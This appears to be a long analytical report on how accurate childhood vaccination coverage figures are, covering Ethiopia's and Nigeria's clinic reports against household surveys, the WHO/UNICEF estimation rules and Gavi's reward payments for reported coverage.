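WHO and UNICEF changed their view of Ethiopia's clinic reports several times. After the 2001 survey they assumed that the reports were 14 points too low. The 2005 DHS put coverage at 32%, which surprised the agencies and the ministry. A 2006 survey found 66%, close to the clinic reports, so WHO and UNICEF decided that the reports were reliable and raised their estimates in line with them for the next six years. There was no new survey in those years, and Gavi awarded Ethiopia $13.96 million in ISS rewards for the increase in reported third doses.

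The 2011 DHS estimate was also surprisingly low, at 36%, and Ethiopia again ran an EPI survey to check. The EPI survey found 60% coverage, compared with 87% in the clinic reports. The ministry agreed on its 10-point downward correction for 2013 with the two agencies, and the agencies kept the deduction for 2014 and 2015. The deduction implied coverage of about 86% for 2015, but the 2016 DHS found 53%.

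Sampling methods can explain part of the difference between the two kinds of survey. The EPI surveys of 2001 and 2006 used the old house-to-house method, which tends to overstate coverage. But the 2012 survey drew its households at random and still found coverage 24 points higher than the DHS had a year earlier. The most likely remaining cause is recall, since the 2011 DHS relied on mothers' memories for 71% of children and the 2012 survey for 37%. According to the 2011 DHS, a third of Ethiopian children had never had a vaccination card, and families had lost more than half of the cards issued.

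In 2008 the Center for Global Development proposed checking how the gap between reported and surveyed coverage changes as surveys become more accurate. If the gap grows, the reports are wrong, and if it shrinks, the surveys are. In Ethiopia the gap was 50 percentage points when 29% of children had a vaccination record, 43 points when 57% did, and 27 points when 63% did. The gap shrank as documentation improved, which supports Gavi's objection, but it was still large in the best-documented survey.

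The surveys disagree widely about how many Ethiopian children had the third dose, but the change in coverage is more relevant to the payments, and neither series shows anything like the improvement the clinics reported. Between 2004 and 2010, administrative coverage rose by about 20 points. The DHS results rose by only 4 points, with an interval from a fall of 1 to a rise of 9. The two EPI surveys of the same period show a fall of 6 points, although the older one probably overstated coverage. Ethiopia may still have earned some of its reward because births were rising.

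Pond and colleagues interviewed 106 regional and local immunization officials in 2017. Most distrusted the DHS, which they thought too small and poorly supervised, and preferred the EPI surveys. One explained that the EPI figure "seems like an average one", since it fell between the DHS and the clinic reports. But falling between two other figures doesn't make a figure more accurate, and the same caution applies to Levine's presumption about the truth. Officials in every region also said that staff over-reported. One said that clinics with high figures win recognition, and that this competition "leads to false report". Even so, the ministry's last six annual performance reports had cited only the clinic figures.

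### Better surveys

WHO rewrote its instructions for vaccination surveys in a 2015 draft, which it finalized in 2018. Survey teams should now list the households in each area, draw the sample centrally and go back to homes where nobody answers instead of replacing them. If a child has no vaccination card, they should look for a record at the clinic. They should also report coverage separately for each source of information, so that readers can see how much of the estimate depends on memory.

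A 2018 survey of a measles campaign in Nigeria followed this guidance. Its organizers expected coverage of 90% and wanted a margin of 8 points in each state, which would have required 101 children if each were chosen individually. To allow for the design effect and for families who would not take part, they raised this to 210 households, seven in each of 30 areas. The old EPI survey had also used 30 groups of seven, but in the 2018 survey interviewers visited households from a computer list instead of choosing the seven themselves.

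The improvements take time and money. Cutts and colleagues expect a survey of this kind to take at least a year from planning to final report. Its results describe clinics' work one to two years earlier. Nigeria's 2016–17 survey team left out the clinic visits because they lacked the resources, even though they saw cards for only 29% of children.

Specialists disagree about how often such surveys are worth doing. Pond and his colleague Sandra Mounier-Jack wanted more of them and thought two within five years was feasible. Cutts and colleagues replied that a ministry may gain more by improving its own records, which would make both clinic reports and later surveys more accurate. They cited the Americas, where the regional health organization had rarely paid for surveys but vaccination programmes had still made strong progress. That advice suits a ministry managing its own clinics better than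 it suits a donor who needs to know whether the ministry's figures are true.

Ignoring recall does not solve the problem either. *Prevalence and Trends of Not Receiving a Dose of DPT-Containing Vaccine*, a 2024 analysis of 81 countries, found more children recorded as never vaccinated where surveys relied more on memory. It still advises against excluding recall, because that would bias the results further.

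### Errors that do not depend on the payment

A survey can be wrong by 10 or 20 points and still serve as a check, provided its errors are unrelated to the payments. A mother who forgets a dose doesn't know whether her country is in ISS, and neither she nor the interviewer earns anything from a higher figure. If surveys miss about the same share of vaccinated children every year, they will understate the increase by that share, but they won't make a country look worse because it has started to receive rewards.

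This limits how much of the ISS gap forgetting could explain. For forgetting to account for the whole difference between the surveys' 7.4 million additional children and the reported 13.9 million, surveys would have had to miss 47% of vaccinated children every year. A country with survey coverage of 60% would then have true coverage of 113%, which is impossible.

The surveys could also have understated the increase in coverage if they had become less accurate over time, for example because schedules grew more complicated. Dansereau and colleagues found no sign that recall was getting worse, and no clear link between its accuracy and the number of doses in the schedule, though few studies covered the longest schedules. The surveys may even have overstated the increase. If a ministry spent some of its grant on printing cards, interviewers would have found written records of third doses that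 mothers would otherwise have forgotten, and over-reporting would have looked smaller than it was.

A survey can be independent of the payments and still not be accurate enough to set them. Dansereau and colleagues recall that WHO's advisory group on immunization warned in 2011 against using survey data of this kind to judge results for financing. An error of 10 points is small compared with a gap like Ethiopia's, but it would hide a yearly gain even more completely than sampling error does. If Gavi had paid for survey results directly, clinics would also have had a reason to write extra doses on the cards, and the errors in the surveys would have started to depend on the payments too.

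## How do WHO and UNICEF settle on one estimate?

WHO and UNICEF combine clinic reports and household surveys into a single coverage estimate for each country, vaccine and year. Clinic reports come every year but are often too high, while surveys are done every few years and can be off by 10 percentage points. Gavi used the combined estimates as its benchmark when calculating how much it had overpaid.

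Until the late 1990s, the agencies published what governments sent them. *Compliance of WHO and UNICEF estimates of national immunization coverage (WUENIC)* (Danovaro-Holliday, Gacic-Dobo and colleagues, 2021) traces the change to an internal review in 1998, which found an apparent fall in world coverage. Coverage appeared to fall because India, Indonesia and Bangladesh had begun to report survey results, which were lower than the clinic totals they replaced. WHO then examined the reports for 1991 to 1996. A quarter were missing, one figure in five changed by more than 10 points from one year to the next, and 17% differed substantially from other sources, mainly surveys.

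In June 2000 the two agencies began estimating coverage for every year from 1980 onward, and they have revised the series annually since. *WHO and UNICEF estimates of national infant immunization coverage* (Burton, Monasch and colleagues, 2009) describes the method as a set of rules of thumb that a joint working group applies to one country at a time. The group decides whether a report or a survey is more likely to be right, rather than averaging the two.

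At first, staff applied the rules by hand, sometimes inconsistently. *A Formal Representation of the WHO and UNICEF Estimates of National Immunization* (Burton, Kowalski and colleagues, 2012) expresses them as "if … then" statements that a computer can run. The agencies first used the program in May 2010. It works in four stages.

### The rules in order

The working group drops any reported coverage of 100% or more. It also drops a report that changes by more than 10 percentage points in a year, unless the ministry can explain the change, for example by a vaccine shortage. The program fills any resulting gap with a straight line between the reports on either side. The group also drops surveys that covered fewer than 300 children or did not represent the whole country.

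At this stage it corrects surveys for mothers' forgetfulness. It assumes that children without cards went on from the first dose to the third as often as children with cards did:

corrected third doses from recall = first doses from recall × (third doses on cards ÷ first doses on cards)

Suppose 45% of the children in a survey have a first dose recorded on a card and 36% have a third, so 80% of the children with a documented first dose finished the series. Mothers recall a first dose for another 30% of the surveyed children but a third dose for only 14%. The uncorrected coverage is 36 + 14, or 50%. The correction assumes that 80% of the children in the recall group also finished, so it replaces the 14 with 30 × 0.8 = 24, which gives 60%.

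The corrected figure can be too high, because mothers tend to overstate first doses and children without cards probably drop out more often. But an uncorrected figure may be far too low, as it was for the Ethiopian children whose clinic records Pond and colleagues checked.

A year with both a government report and a household survey is an "anchor point". If the two coverage figures are within 10 percentage points of each other, WHO and UNICEF use the government's figure. Otherwise, they use the survey's.

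Under this rule, when a survey finds 80%, a ministry that reported 89% gets an estimate of 89%, while a ministry that reported 91% gets 80%. Moderate over-reporting therefore raises the estimate, and only larger over-reporting is corrected. Reports are more often above surveys than below them, so choosing the report whenever the two are close tends to make the estimates too high.

If the surveys agreed with the reports at both neighbouring anchor points, the program uses the reports for the years between. Otherwise it calibrates the reports, keeping their rises and falls but shifting them to the level of the anchor points. After the last survey it continues with the reports, shifted if that survey contradicted them. The working group can also ignore the reports and interpolate in a straight line between the anchor points, which it does when the reports follow no consistent pattern relative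 to the surveys.

**Comparing vaccines.** More children must have had a first dose of DTP than a third. If a country's figures suggest the opposite, or it reported no first doses, the program estimates first-dose coverage (DTP1) from DTP3, with both in percent:

DTP1 = DTP3 + 16.67 + 0.4799 × DTP3 − 0.0066 × DTP3²

Third-dose coverage of 60% gives first-dose coverage of about 82%.

The working group can override any of these results if it records a reason. It might reinstate a survey of 299 children, or accept a sudden fall in coverage because it knows that vaccine ran out. It also sends its drafts to each government and may revise them after the government replies. This helps it learn about strikes and shortages, but it also lets a ministry argue for a higher figure.

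The agencies have been frank about how much their estimates rely on judgement. Burton and colleagues wrote in 2009 that they had "no theoretical foundation for selecting rules and no validation of their reliability".

### An invented country

Suppose a country reports coverage every year from 2003 to 2010 and has survey estimates for 2004 and 2008, both corrected for recall.

| Year | Reported | Survey | Estimate | Reason |
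|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 70% | | 58% | Report minus 12 points, the gap found in 2004 |
| 2004 | 72% | 60% | 60% | Gap of 12 points, so the survey |
| 2005 | 75% | | 66% | Report minus 9 |
| 2006 | 96% | | 72% | Report dropped; 78% from the years on either side, minus 6 |
| 2007 | 81% | | 78% | Report minus 3 |
| 2008 | 84% | 78% | 84% | Gap of 6 points, so the report |
| 2009 | 86% | | 86% | Report |
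| 2010 | 89% | | 89% | Report |

The table uses the simplest form of calibration. The estimate is 12 points below reported coverage in 2004 and equal to it in 2008, so the deduction shrinks by 3 points a year.

Between 2004 and 2008, coverage rose by 12 points in the government reports and 18 points in the surveys, but 24 points in the estimates. The estimates rose more because their source changed from a survey in 2004 to a government report in 2008, which was 6 points above that year's survey. A donor that paid for increases in the estimate would pay for a larger improvement than either source showed. The working group could notice this and override the result, but the rules alone would not prevent it.

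### The Indian states

Bhatnagar, Gupta and colleagues (2016) applied the same rules to 17 states for 1999 to 2013 in *Estimation of child vaccination coverage at state and national levels in India*. The team, from the government's immunization programme, WHO and UNICEF, held a two-day workshop where state officials explained oddities in their figures.

Of the 253 estimates for DTP3, 139 (55%) came from surveys alone and only 25 (10%) from administrative reports, which give what clinics reported for the year in question. The other 89 (35%) were interpolated between anchor points or extrapolated beyond them.

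Chhattisgarh, in central India, had three coverage figures for children born in 2005. The team rejected the administrative figure because it was 120%. It also rejected the National Family Health Survey, India's version of the DHS, because it doubted how interviewers had collected vaccination histories. It therefore used the third figure, from a 2006 coverage survey. The team rejected the National Family Health Survey for every state, so this one judgement, which a rule about 10-point gaps would not have settled, affected the whole series.

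India's national estimate for DTP3 rose from 59% in 1999 to 83% in 2013, with most of the gain before 2010. Earlier estimates, which relied mainly on administrative reports, rose and fell in ways that Bhatnagar and colleagues considered implausible. The new series is smoother and so easier to believe, but it is smooth partly because the team discarded unexplained jumps and drew straight lines across the gaps. India's government adopted the new figures in 2015.

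Large corrections are common elsewhere too. The Center for Global Development's *Routine Vaccination Data Is Becoming Systematically Biased Toward Optimism* compared governments' estimates with those of WHO and UNICEF for a range of vaccines. By 2017 the agencies were lowering more than a quarter of the figures from low-income countries by 10 percentage points or more, and raising only about 1% by as much.

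### Stars instead of confidence intervals

The estimates have no confidence intervals, because they don't come from a statistical model that could produce one. Since 2012 the agencies have published a "grade of confidence" of one to three stars instead. Brown, Burton and colleagues (2013), in *An Introduction to the Grade of Confidence Used to Characterize Uncertainty*, explain that it depends on three comparisons:

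- the coverage that the government reported
- the coverage recalculated from the government's count of vaccinated children and the United Nations' estimate of the number of infants
- any survey within two years, before or after

A source supports the estimate if it is less than 10 points away and challenges it if it is further away. An estimate gets three stars if all three sources support it and no survey challenges it. It gets two stars if at least one source supports it and none challenges it, and one star if any source challenges it or none supports it.

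Suppose the United Nations' estimate of the number of infants in the invented country is 5% higher than the ministry's. The 2004 coverage estimate comes straight from a survey, but it gets one star because the ministry's report is 12 points higher. The 2005 estimate gets three stars, although no survey describes that year. The ministry's report is 9 points above it, the coverage recalculated with the UN's infant count is about 5 points above it, and the 2004 survey is 6 points below it.

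The stars therefore measure agreement between sources, but the sources are not fully independent, because reported coverage and recalculated coverage both use the ministry's count of doses. If clinics reported doses they never gave, both would be too high, and a survey 9 points below the estimate would still count as support. Brown and colleagues warn that even a three-star estimate may be wrong. They also point out that the grade is the same whether a survey included 350 children or 5,000, and whether surveyors saw vaccination cards for 30% of the children or 80%.

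Some users have drawn conclusions that the national estimates can't support. The Global Vaccine Action Plan treated a country's district figures as "valid" if the WHO/UNICEF national estimate was at least 90% or matched the administrative figure. David Brown, one of the grade's designers, examined 2016 district figures from 96 countries and found that 76 had at least one district above 100%. In Bangladesh, which the plan's monitors counted as having met both the national and district targets, 97% of districts had figures above 100%.

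### A second estimator

In 2008, Lim and colleagues at IHME published the first full alternative to the agencies' series of estimates. It implied that both the agencies' estimates and the governments' reports were too high.

| World DTP3 coverage | WHO/UNICEF | IHME (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 75% | 65% (60–68%) |
| 2006 | 81% | 74% (70–77%) |

In both years the agencies' figure is above the top of IHME's interval. Their own estimate for 1990 is below the 80% target that they announced as met in 1991.

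The agencies stood by their estimates in their 2009 letter and answered more fully in the 2012 paper. In that paper, Burton and colleagues compared 3,864 pairs of estimates and found that 77% of the agencies' figures were inside IHME's 95% bounds. This is weak reassurance, because they also describe those bounds as wide in years without a survey. IHME's figure was typically lower, with a median difference of 5 points, and Lim and colleagues also found a difference in that direction.

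The largest differences between IHME's estimates and the agencies' came from particular choices. For Equatorial Guinea in 1990, IHME estimated 12.5% and the agencies 77%, because the agencies had accepted two surveys that IHME left out. For Rwanda in 1994, the year of the genocide, IHME estimated 89.4% and the agencies 23%. The agencies' judgement was much better than IHME's statistical model there, because they had accepted the collapse that the government reported, while IHME's series showed no effect.

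Burton and colleagues also object that IHME applies a weak general relationship between reports and surveys to countries that have no surveys. *Measuring routine childhood vaccination coverage in 204 countries and territories, 1980–2019*, IHME's later set of estimates, criticizes the 10-point threshold, below which the agencies leave a report uncorrected. It argues that a statistical model can track how the bias in reports changes over time, give more weight to better data and quantify the uncertainty of the result.

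The two groups use many of the same reports and surveys, so when their estimates disagree, others may be able to trace the difference to a decision they can examine, such as leaving out the surveys in Equatorial Guinea. With only one estimate, readers could see that the agencies had dropped a survey but would find it much harder to tell whether this mattered. Comparing the estimates can't reveal errors in the data both groups use, though. If mothers forget doses or interviewers cannot reach a war zone, both estimates may be wrong.

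### The estimates in 2026

The method is still a set of rules. In a 2021 self-assessment, Danovaro-Holliday and colleagues judged that it fully met 17 of 18 criteria for transparent health estimates and only partly met the other, on evaluating alternative models. The criteria concern openness, so an inaccurate estimate could satisfy them all. Outside expert panels reviewed and supported the approach between 2009 and 2019, and by 2021 WHO was working with IHME to compare the WHO and UNICEF estimates with IHME's.

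In September 2024 the team behind the estimates proposed a standing group of independent advisers to help improve the method, according to the *Report from the World Health Organization's immunization and vaccines-related implementation research advisory committee*. By then the series covered 15 vaccine doses, and users increasingly wanted estimates for areas within countries.

In the July 2026 release, WHO estimated that 90% of the world's infants received a first dose in 2025 and 85% completed three doses, both one percentage point higher than in 2024. Hindustan Times' *679,000 'zero-dose' Indian children didn't receive single dose of vaccine* reports that global coverage was still a point below its 2019 level and had barely moved since 2009.

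A one-point change is small compared with the likely errors. In 2009 Burton and colleagues thought that any national figure could be wrong by at least 3 points, and perhaps by as many as 20. Averaging across the world partly cancels random errors, but not a bias that many countries share. Estimates for the most recent years are also the least certain, because interviewers have usually not yet surveyed those children. allAfrica's *Childhood Vaccination Rate Increases Slightly, but Millions Remain Unprotected* (2026) reports that fewer countries ran national immunization surveys in 2025, which will leave more of these estimates unchecked.

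A small error in estimated coverage can also produce a large error in the number of children who missed a dose. *Description of WHO and UNICEF estimates of national immunization coverage compliance* explains that the agencies calculate this number by subtracting estimated coverage from 100% and multiplying the result by the number of surviving infants. The release counts 679,000 "zero-dose" children in India, who received no vaccine in their first year. India had about 25 million births a year in the period that Bhatnagar and colleagues studied. With that many infants, an error of one percentage point in first-dose coverage would add or remove about 250,000 children, more than a third of the published total.

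## What changed after 2008, and did the gap close?

Gavi had doubts about countries' coverage reports before *The Lancet* published the study by Lim and colleagues. According to Gavi's reply to that study, an independent evaluation it had commissioned in 2007 found that ISS helped raise coverage, but that some countries might be over- or under-reporting. Gavi then asked the Swiss Tropical Institute to examine how countries collect immunization data. In 2008 it also set up a task team of outside experts to advise it on the results.

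The Swiss study included a questionnaire sent to 260 people in November 2008. Weber and Bosch-Capblanch (2009), in *Consultancy services for conducting an evaluation of immunisation coverage monitoring methodology*, analysed the first 55 replies, 47 of them from institutions in the countries, mostly immunization managers and local WHO and UNICEF staff. Respondents used clinic reports more than any other source, but they thought the DHS, EPI surveys and WHO's estimates were more accurate. They approved of performance payments in principle but worried about which indicator to use and how accurate it had to be. So few replies can't represent everyone who works with the figures, but they suggest that the people closest to the clinic reports already doubted them.

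Weber and Bosch-Capblanch wanted Gavi and others to concentrate on improving the clinic reporting system. Murray, by contrast, told the University of Washington that performance payments would always create an incentive to over-report, and that the remedy was independent monitoring and rigorous measurement. Better record-keeping means fewer lost sheets and addition errors, but it doesn't remove a ministry's reason to prefer a high figure.

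### Three months without payments

The task team had just met for two days when the study came out on 12 December 2008. Its members included people from WHO, UNICEF, the World Bank, the Norwegian government, Harvard, *The Lancet* and IHME itself, and Gavi invited Murray to join. According to Gavi (2008), members questioned the study's methods and agreed that it was "only indicative" until someone confirmed the figures country by country. Gavi officials nevertheless called for more use of household surveys to monitor aid.

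Gavi suspended ISS payments while the team worked, and Development Today's *GAVI halts reward payments. Study reveals bogus vaccine reporting* (2008) described the suspension as a response to the study. In March 2009 the team recommended that Gavi keep ISS, resume payments as soon as possible and calculate rewards from the WHO/UNICEF estimates. It also recommended basing part of each reward on the percentage of children immunized, so that countries would earn less from population growth alone.

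In its March announcement, Gavi said the team had recommended that it "continue to use" the WHO/UNICEF estimates to calculate rewards. But in January Gavi had said that the scheme, which paid on administrative data, was never designed to use those estimates, so the change was bigger than the announcement suggested. The team that chose the estimates as the benchmark included members from WHO and UNICEF.

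Gavi lifted the suspension in early March for all but seven countries. It had removed five from its initial list of 12 countries with data discrepancies because they had since improved their data collection. Those improvements were a good reason to expect better reports in future, but they did not settle whether Gavi had overpaid the five countries.

The researchers objected, Development Today reported, that Gavi had resumed payments without addressing their key finding. The task team had answered part of this objection by proposing a different benchmark, but it had not proposed that Gavi pay for results measured independently of governments, which is closer to what Murray had asked for. Gavi did not announce that it would recover any money.

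Gavi was much stricter about how countries spent the money. In its reply to an evaluation of its first phase, Gavi acknowledged one case of inappropriate use of ISS funds, in Uganda, and said its Board had approved a new policy on transparency and financial monitoring in October 2008. When Gavi suspected misuse, it suspended support at once and tried to recover the money. A country that overstated how many children it had immunized and then spent its reward on vaccination had broken no rule.

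### The payments that replaced ISS

Gavi later dropped ISS and moved the rewards into its grants for health system strengthening, which pay for supervision, training, refrigerated storage and similar needs. The new arrangement began in 2012, and Gavi assessed the first countries in 2014. In 2018 Gavi commissioned Duke University to review these payments. The reviewers' country case studies, which Gavi published as an annex, allow a comparison of the two schemes.

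| | ISS | Performance payments, 2014–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| What earned money where coverage was low | Additional children reported with DTP3 | Additional children with DTP3 or a first dose of measles vaccine |
| What earned money where coverage was 90% or more | The same | Keeping DTP3 coverage high, and having enough districts with coverage above 80% |
| Amount | $20 a child | Apparently $30 a child where coverage was low, otherwise a fixed sum |
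| Main check on the figures | Recount of clinic records | Comparison with WHO/UNICEF estimates |
| If the check failed | No reward, and a second audit later | No reward, though some fragile countries could use the money to improve their data |

The $30 figure is an inference from Gavi's six payments to Laos, three for DTP3 and three for measles vaccine, which ranged from $126,690 to $842,310. The largest amount that divides all six evenly is $30.

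Paying for measles vaccine as well as DTP3 gave ministries less reason to concentrate on a single indicator, but it also gave them a reason to inflate a second figure. Tanzania, by contrast, could earn fixed sums of $800,000 a year for its DTP3 coverage and another $800,000 for its districts, and reporting an extra 10,000 children would not have increased either amount. Countries paid this way mainly needed to stay at or above the 90% line, since a small fall below it could cost them a whole payment.

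Gavi also tightened its requirements for checking data. As Victoria Fan and McQueston (2014), in *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification*, explain, the 2013 guidelines based performance payments on administrative data and said only that estimates and surveys would serve to verify them. The 2014 guidelines were more specific:

- A country needed an independent way to assess the quality of its administrative data, which the grant could help to pay for.
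- It had to carry out two household surveys every five years.
- If its coverage figures differed by more than 5%, it had to explain why and plan how to improve its monitoring.

The survey requirement later became weaker. Gavi's *2016-2020 Strategy Indicator Definitions* (2018) refer to a minimum of one household survey in five years, half the earlier number. Wagai and colleagues described the same rule in 2021, writing that a country applying for Gavi's support must have had a national coverage survey within the last five years and must also run a survey after every vaccination campaign that Gavi supports. A DHS or MICS counts as the national survey, so a country doesn't need to organize a separate one.

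### Did Gavi stop paying on inflated figures?

Ethiopia shows the change most clearly. Under ISS, Gavi awarded it $13.96 million for a rise in reported third doses that household surveys did not confirm. Under the new rules, Gavi assessed Ethiopia every year from 2014 to 2017 and paid it nothing, because the country's own figures differed too much from the WHO/UNICEF estimates.

The reviewers found that Ethiopia had chosen to use its administrative data "for political reasons", although it knew that the difference between those data and the WHO/UNICEF estimates would disqualify it. They calculated that if it had used the estimates, it would have earned a DTP3 reward in both 2014 and 2015, and a measles vaccine reward in 2015. This suggests that the ministry valued its high figures more than the payments, and that taking away the money would not have made it report lower ones. However, none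 of the three people the reviewers interviewed could explain how a country qualified for a reward, so officials may not have fully understood what they were giving up.

The benchmark that disqualified Ethiopia was also high compared with survey results. The review gives the WHO/UNICEF estimate for 2015 as 77%, while the 2016 DHS found 53% for the same year. That DHS may have missed some vaccinated children, but a 24-point difference is too large to ignore. If Ethiopia had accepted the estimates, Gavi would have paid it for a rise to 77% that the best available survey contradicted.

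Moderate over-reporting can also remain in the WHO/UNICEF estimate, because the rules normally set the estimate equal to the reported figure when that figure is within 10 points of a survey. Comparing a report with the estimate is therefore a much weaker test than comparing it with the survey.

Gavi had even weaker checks on its rewards for district coverage. WHO and UNICEF publish national estimates, so the share of districts above 80% coverage depended on the districts' own figures. Tanzania qualified for this reward in 2016 and 2017. In 2017, 45% of its districts reported DTP3 coverage above 100%, probably because the population figures were wrong, and the same error can lift a district over the 80% line. One Tanzanian official told the reviewers, "We also improved the reporting at district level to qualify for PBF" (performance-based funding). That could mean more accurate reports or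 more complete ones, and either could raise a district's figure.

Gavi therefore stopped rewarding the largest discrepancies in national figures. It still accepted smaller ones, and district figures that nobody had checked against a survey. The amounts at stake were also lower than under ISS. Laos earned $2.3 million in three years, and Gavi had paid only $800,000 of the $4 million that Tanzania earned by June 2018.

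### Did the reports move closer to the surveys?

Stricter payment rules could also have led governments to report more accurately. The longest comparison, by the Center for Global Development, examined how much WHO and UNICEF changed governments' estimates between 1999 and 2017. In 1999 the agencies lowered low-income countries' figures by less than one percentage point on average. By 2017 they were lowering them by six points, and lower-middle-income countries' figures by three.

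Across low- and lower-middle-income countries, the typical correction stayed at about six points over those years, whether the agencies were raising or lowering a figure. If, for example, the agencies raised one country's figure by six points and lowered another's by six, the average size of a correction would be six points, but the corrections would cancel out. If they lowered both by six, the average size would be the same, but all of it would be over-reporting. Governments' errors were about the same size in 2017 as in 1999, but far more of them made coverage look better.

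This trend could have causes other than worse reporting. The Center for Global Development says it doesn't really know the reason and mentions that WHO and UNICEF may have changed their standards. More frequent surveys could also have exposed errors that had gone unnoticed. Fan and McQueston raised this possibility in 2014, when they asked whether the new checks would make administrative data more accurate or "simply uncover over-reporting".

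The analysis also classifies countries by their income in 2022–23, so its low-income group consists of those that were still poor two decades after ISS began. Many of the poorest countries have been through wars or the collapse of public services, which can damage record-keeping even without payments. The trend may therefore reflect these countries' circumstances more than Gavi's rules, but it gives no sign that their reports became more reliable after 2008. ISS had ended by 2014 and the bias was still there in 2017, which fits the earlier evidence that the payments were only one cause of it.

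Rau and colleagues instead flagged anomalies, such as missing or inconsistent figures, in the reports that 194 countries submitted between 2000 and 2019. The probability of a flag was 18.2% worldwide, 6.3% in South-East Asia and 29.7% in the Americas. The Americas have some of the strongest immunization programmes outside the rich countries, so a high rate of flags there doesn't imply that clinics invented more doses. Flags identify reports that look wrong, so they would miss a ministry that reported a plausible but false 88% every year.

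Gavi's own measure for 2016 to 2020 was the percentage of supported countries whose reported administrative coverage was less than 10 percentage points from the latest national survey. Gavi considered basing the limit on the surveys' confidence intervals but rejected this because those intervals cover only sampling error. Gavi also counted any country that reported coverage above 100% as failing.

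The indicator's denominator leaves out countries that have had no survey in the past five years, so the score can rise even if no country's reports improve. Suppose 10 countries receive support, 8 of them have a recent survey, and 4 of those 8 report coverage within 10 points of it. The score is 50%. If the surveys of two of the other four then become too old to count, the score rises to 4 out of 6, or 67%. Gavi also tracks the share of countries with a recent survey, so a careful reader could notice the change.

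In an account of its work in 2019, Gavi said that data quality, measured as the difference between administrative and survey estimates, had been "stable since 2017". The gap had neither closed nor grown. But surveys are infrequent and describe vaccinations given a year or more earlier, so if clinics had begun to report more accurately in 2017, most of the improvement would not yet have appeared in the figures.

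According to the DHS figures, Ethiopia's gap narrowed from 50 points in 2010 to 35 in 2017. It narrowed because the survey figures rose, while the coverage that clinics reported did not fall.

### Did more children get vaccinated?

Studies of Gavi's support as a whole mostly find a gain in coverage, but they don't separate the years before and after the change of rules. Jaupart and colleagues estimated that eligibility for Gavi's support led to 12.2 fewer deaths of children under five per 1,000 live births (95% interval 4.8 to 19.7), including 6.2 fewer infant deaths. This result doesn't depend on clinic reports of vaccination. In most poor countries these death rates come mainly from household surveys that ask mothers about their children's births and deaths, so a ministry can't improve them by inflating vaccination counts.

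Vaccines may not account for all of that difference. In the same years, donors paid for mosquito nets and HIV treatment in many countries that Gavi supported. Jaupart and colleagues controlled for population and the size of the economy, but those controls would not remove the effect of other health aid.

Nobody has shown that the later performance payments raised coverage. The Duke reviewers thought that separating the effect of the rewards from other influences was beyond the scope of their work. In Laos, DTP3 coverage rose from 78% in 2011 to 89% in 2015 according to the WHO/UNICEF estimates, then fell to 82% in 2016 when a polio outbreak took staff away from routine vaccination. One official there called the rewards a "quite clever mechanism", but another said they were "more or less undiscussed and uncelebrated".

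Delays probably weakened the incentive further. Gavi disbursed Tanzania's reward for its 2014 results in December 2017, and the money went to the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a non-profit, mostly to expand and repair a vaccine warehouse. A small payment three years later gives a ministry little reason to report vaccinations that did not happen or to vaccinate more children.

### Nigeria and its 2016–17 survey

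A survey can also help children by persuading a government to change its vaccination programme, even when no reward depends on the result. Nigeria is the best-known example, and its clinic reports had been unreliable for years. *Limitations of using administratively reported immunization data* (2014) found that in 12 states, reported DTP3 coverage was typically 46% to 114% higher than survey coverage. Between 2012 and 2013 the number of doses districts reported rose by an average of 90%, after falling in the two years before, and it is hard to believe that vaccination really expanded that much in one year.

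Gunnala, Ogbuanu and colleagues (2016), in *Routine Vaccination Coverage in Northern Nigeria*, then surveyed 40 northern districts where the risk of polio was high. The surveyors were polio programme staff who did not work in the clinics. In each district, they aimed to visit seven households with a young child in each of 30 areas, and supervisors used GPS coordinates to confirm that the teams had gone to the right places. Median third-dose coverage was 14%. In every district, the official 2013 figure was higher than the survey's, by 9 to 139 percentage points, and in 15 districts it was above 100%.

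| District | Reported coverage, 2013 | Survey coverage, 2014–15 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Birnin Kudu | 161% | 22% (13–31) |
| Kware | 115% | 1% (0–3) |
| Zaria | 107% | 7% (5–12) |
| Abuja Metropolitan Area Council | 72% | 63% (53–72) |
| Itas/Gadau | 51% | 39% (27–51) |
| Jega | 40% | 5% (2–12) |

The researchers chose districts where they expected low coverage, and they replaced households that did not take part, so the results don't describe northern Nigeria as a whole. Cards were also missing for many children, and some mothers must have forgotten doses, but forgetting can't explain the gap between 115% and 1%.

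The table also shows how bad figures can misdirect help. A manager relying on clinic reports would have sent extra staff to Itas/Gadau, which reported 51% coverage, long before Kware, which reported 115%. According to the survey, 39 of every 100 children in Itas/Gadau were vaccinated, compared with one in Kware. Inflated reports cost Gavi money, but in places like Kware they could also leave children without a vaccinator because the district appeared to have no problem.

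The 2016–17 national survey gave similar results. Wagai and colleagues report third-dose coverage of 33.3%, compared with the 57% to 74% that clinics had reported for 2010 to 2014. About 40% of children aged 12 to 23 months had received none of the basic vaccines. That share was 60.5% in the northwest and 7.5% in the southeast, and 49% in rural areas compared with 20% in towns. Only 14.2% of children had a card showing a third dose given at the right age and interval, but that figure is certainly too low as an estimate of coverage because interviewers saw cards for only 29% of children.

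In June 2017 the Nigerian government declared a state of public health concern over routine immunization and set up a national emergency centre to coordinate the response. It also began repeated district surveys using lot quality assurance sampling. Interviewers visit a small sample of children and class the district as passing or failing a coverage target, which requires far fewer interviews than a precise estimate of coverage. Managers get results soon enough to act on them, rather than waiting several years for the next DHS.

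It is less clear why the government acted on this survey. Earlier surveys had put coverage at between 38% and 68%, so officials who disliked the lowest figure could point to another. For 2016–17 the government and UNICEF combined the national immunization survey with the MICS, and Nigeria's statistics bureau carried out the fieldwork. This produced a single new figure that officials could not easily dismiss as foreign.

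Coverage appears to have risen afterwards, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The 2018 DHS found much higher third-dose coverage than the 2016–17 survey, though part of the difference came from how the two surveys weighted states. Most children in the 2018 survey were born between late 2016 and late 2017, so some had been due for their third dose before the emergency centre existed. A survey taken after a measles campaign in late 2017 and early 2018 found that the campaign had reached children more evenly than routine services had. Interviewers for that survey could not enter 101 of the 2,340 selected areas, mostly because of fighting in the northeast, where routine coverage was among the lowest in the country.

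## Who pays for the surveys, and who can influence them?

Nigeria's statistics bureau did the interviews for the 2016–17 survey, so one part of the government was measuring the work of another. Most DHS and MICS surveys work this way. Donors pay much of the cost and outside specialists set the method, but the country's government usually supplies the list of areas, hires the interviewers and owns the data.

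### Who does what

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) set up the DHS programme in 1984 and was its main funder until 2025. ICF, an American consulting firm, runs it. UNICEF has run MICS since 1995. A DHS covers between 5,000 and 30,000 households, according to the National Academies' *Brief Description of Various Household Surveys Cited in the Report*.

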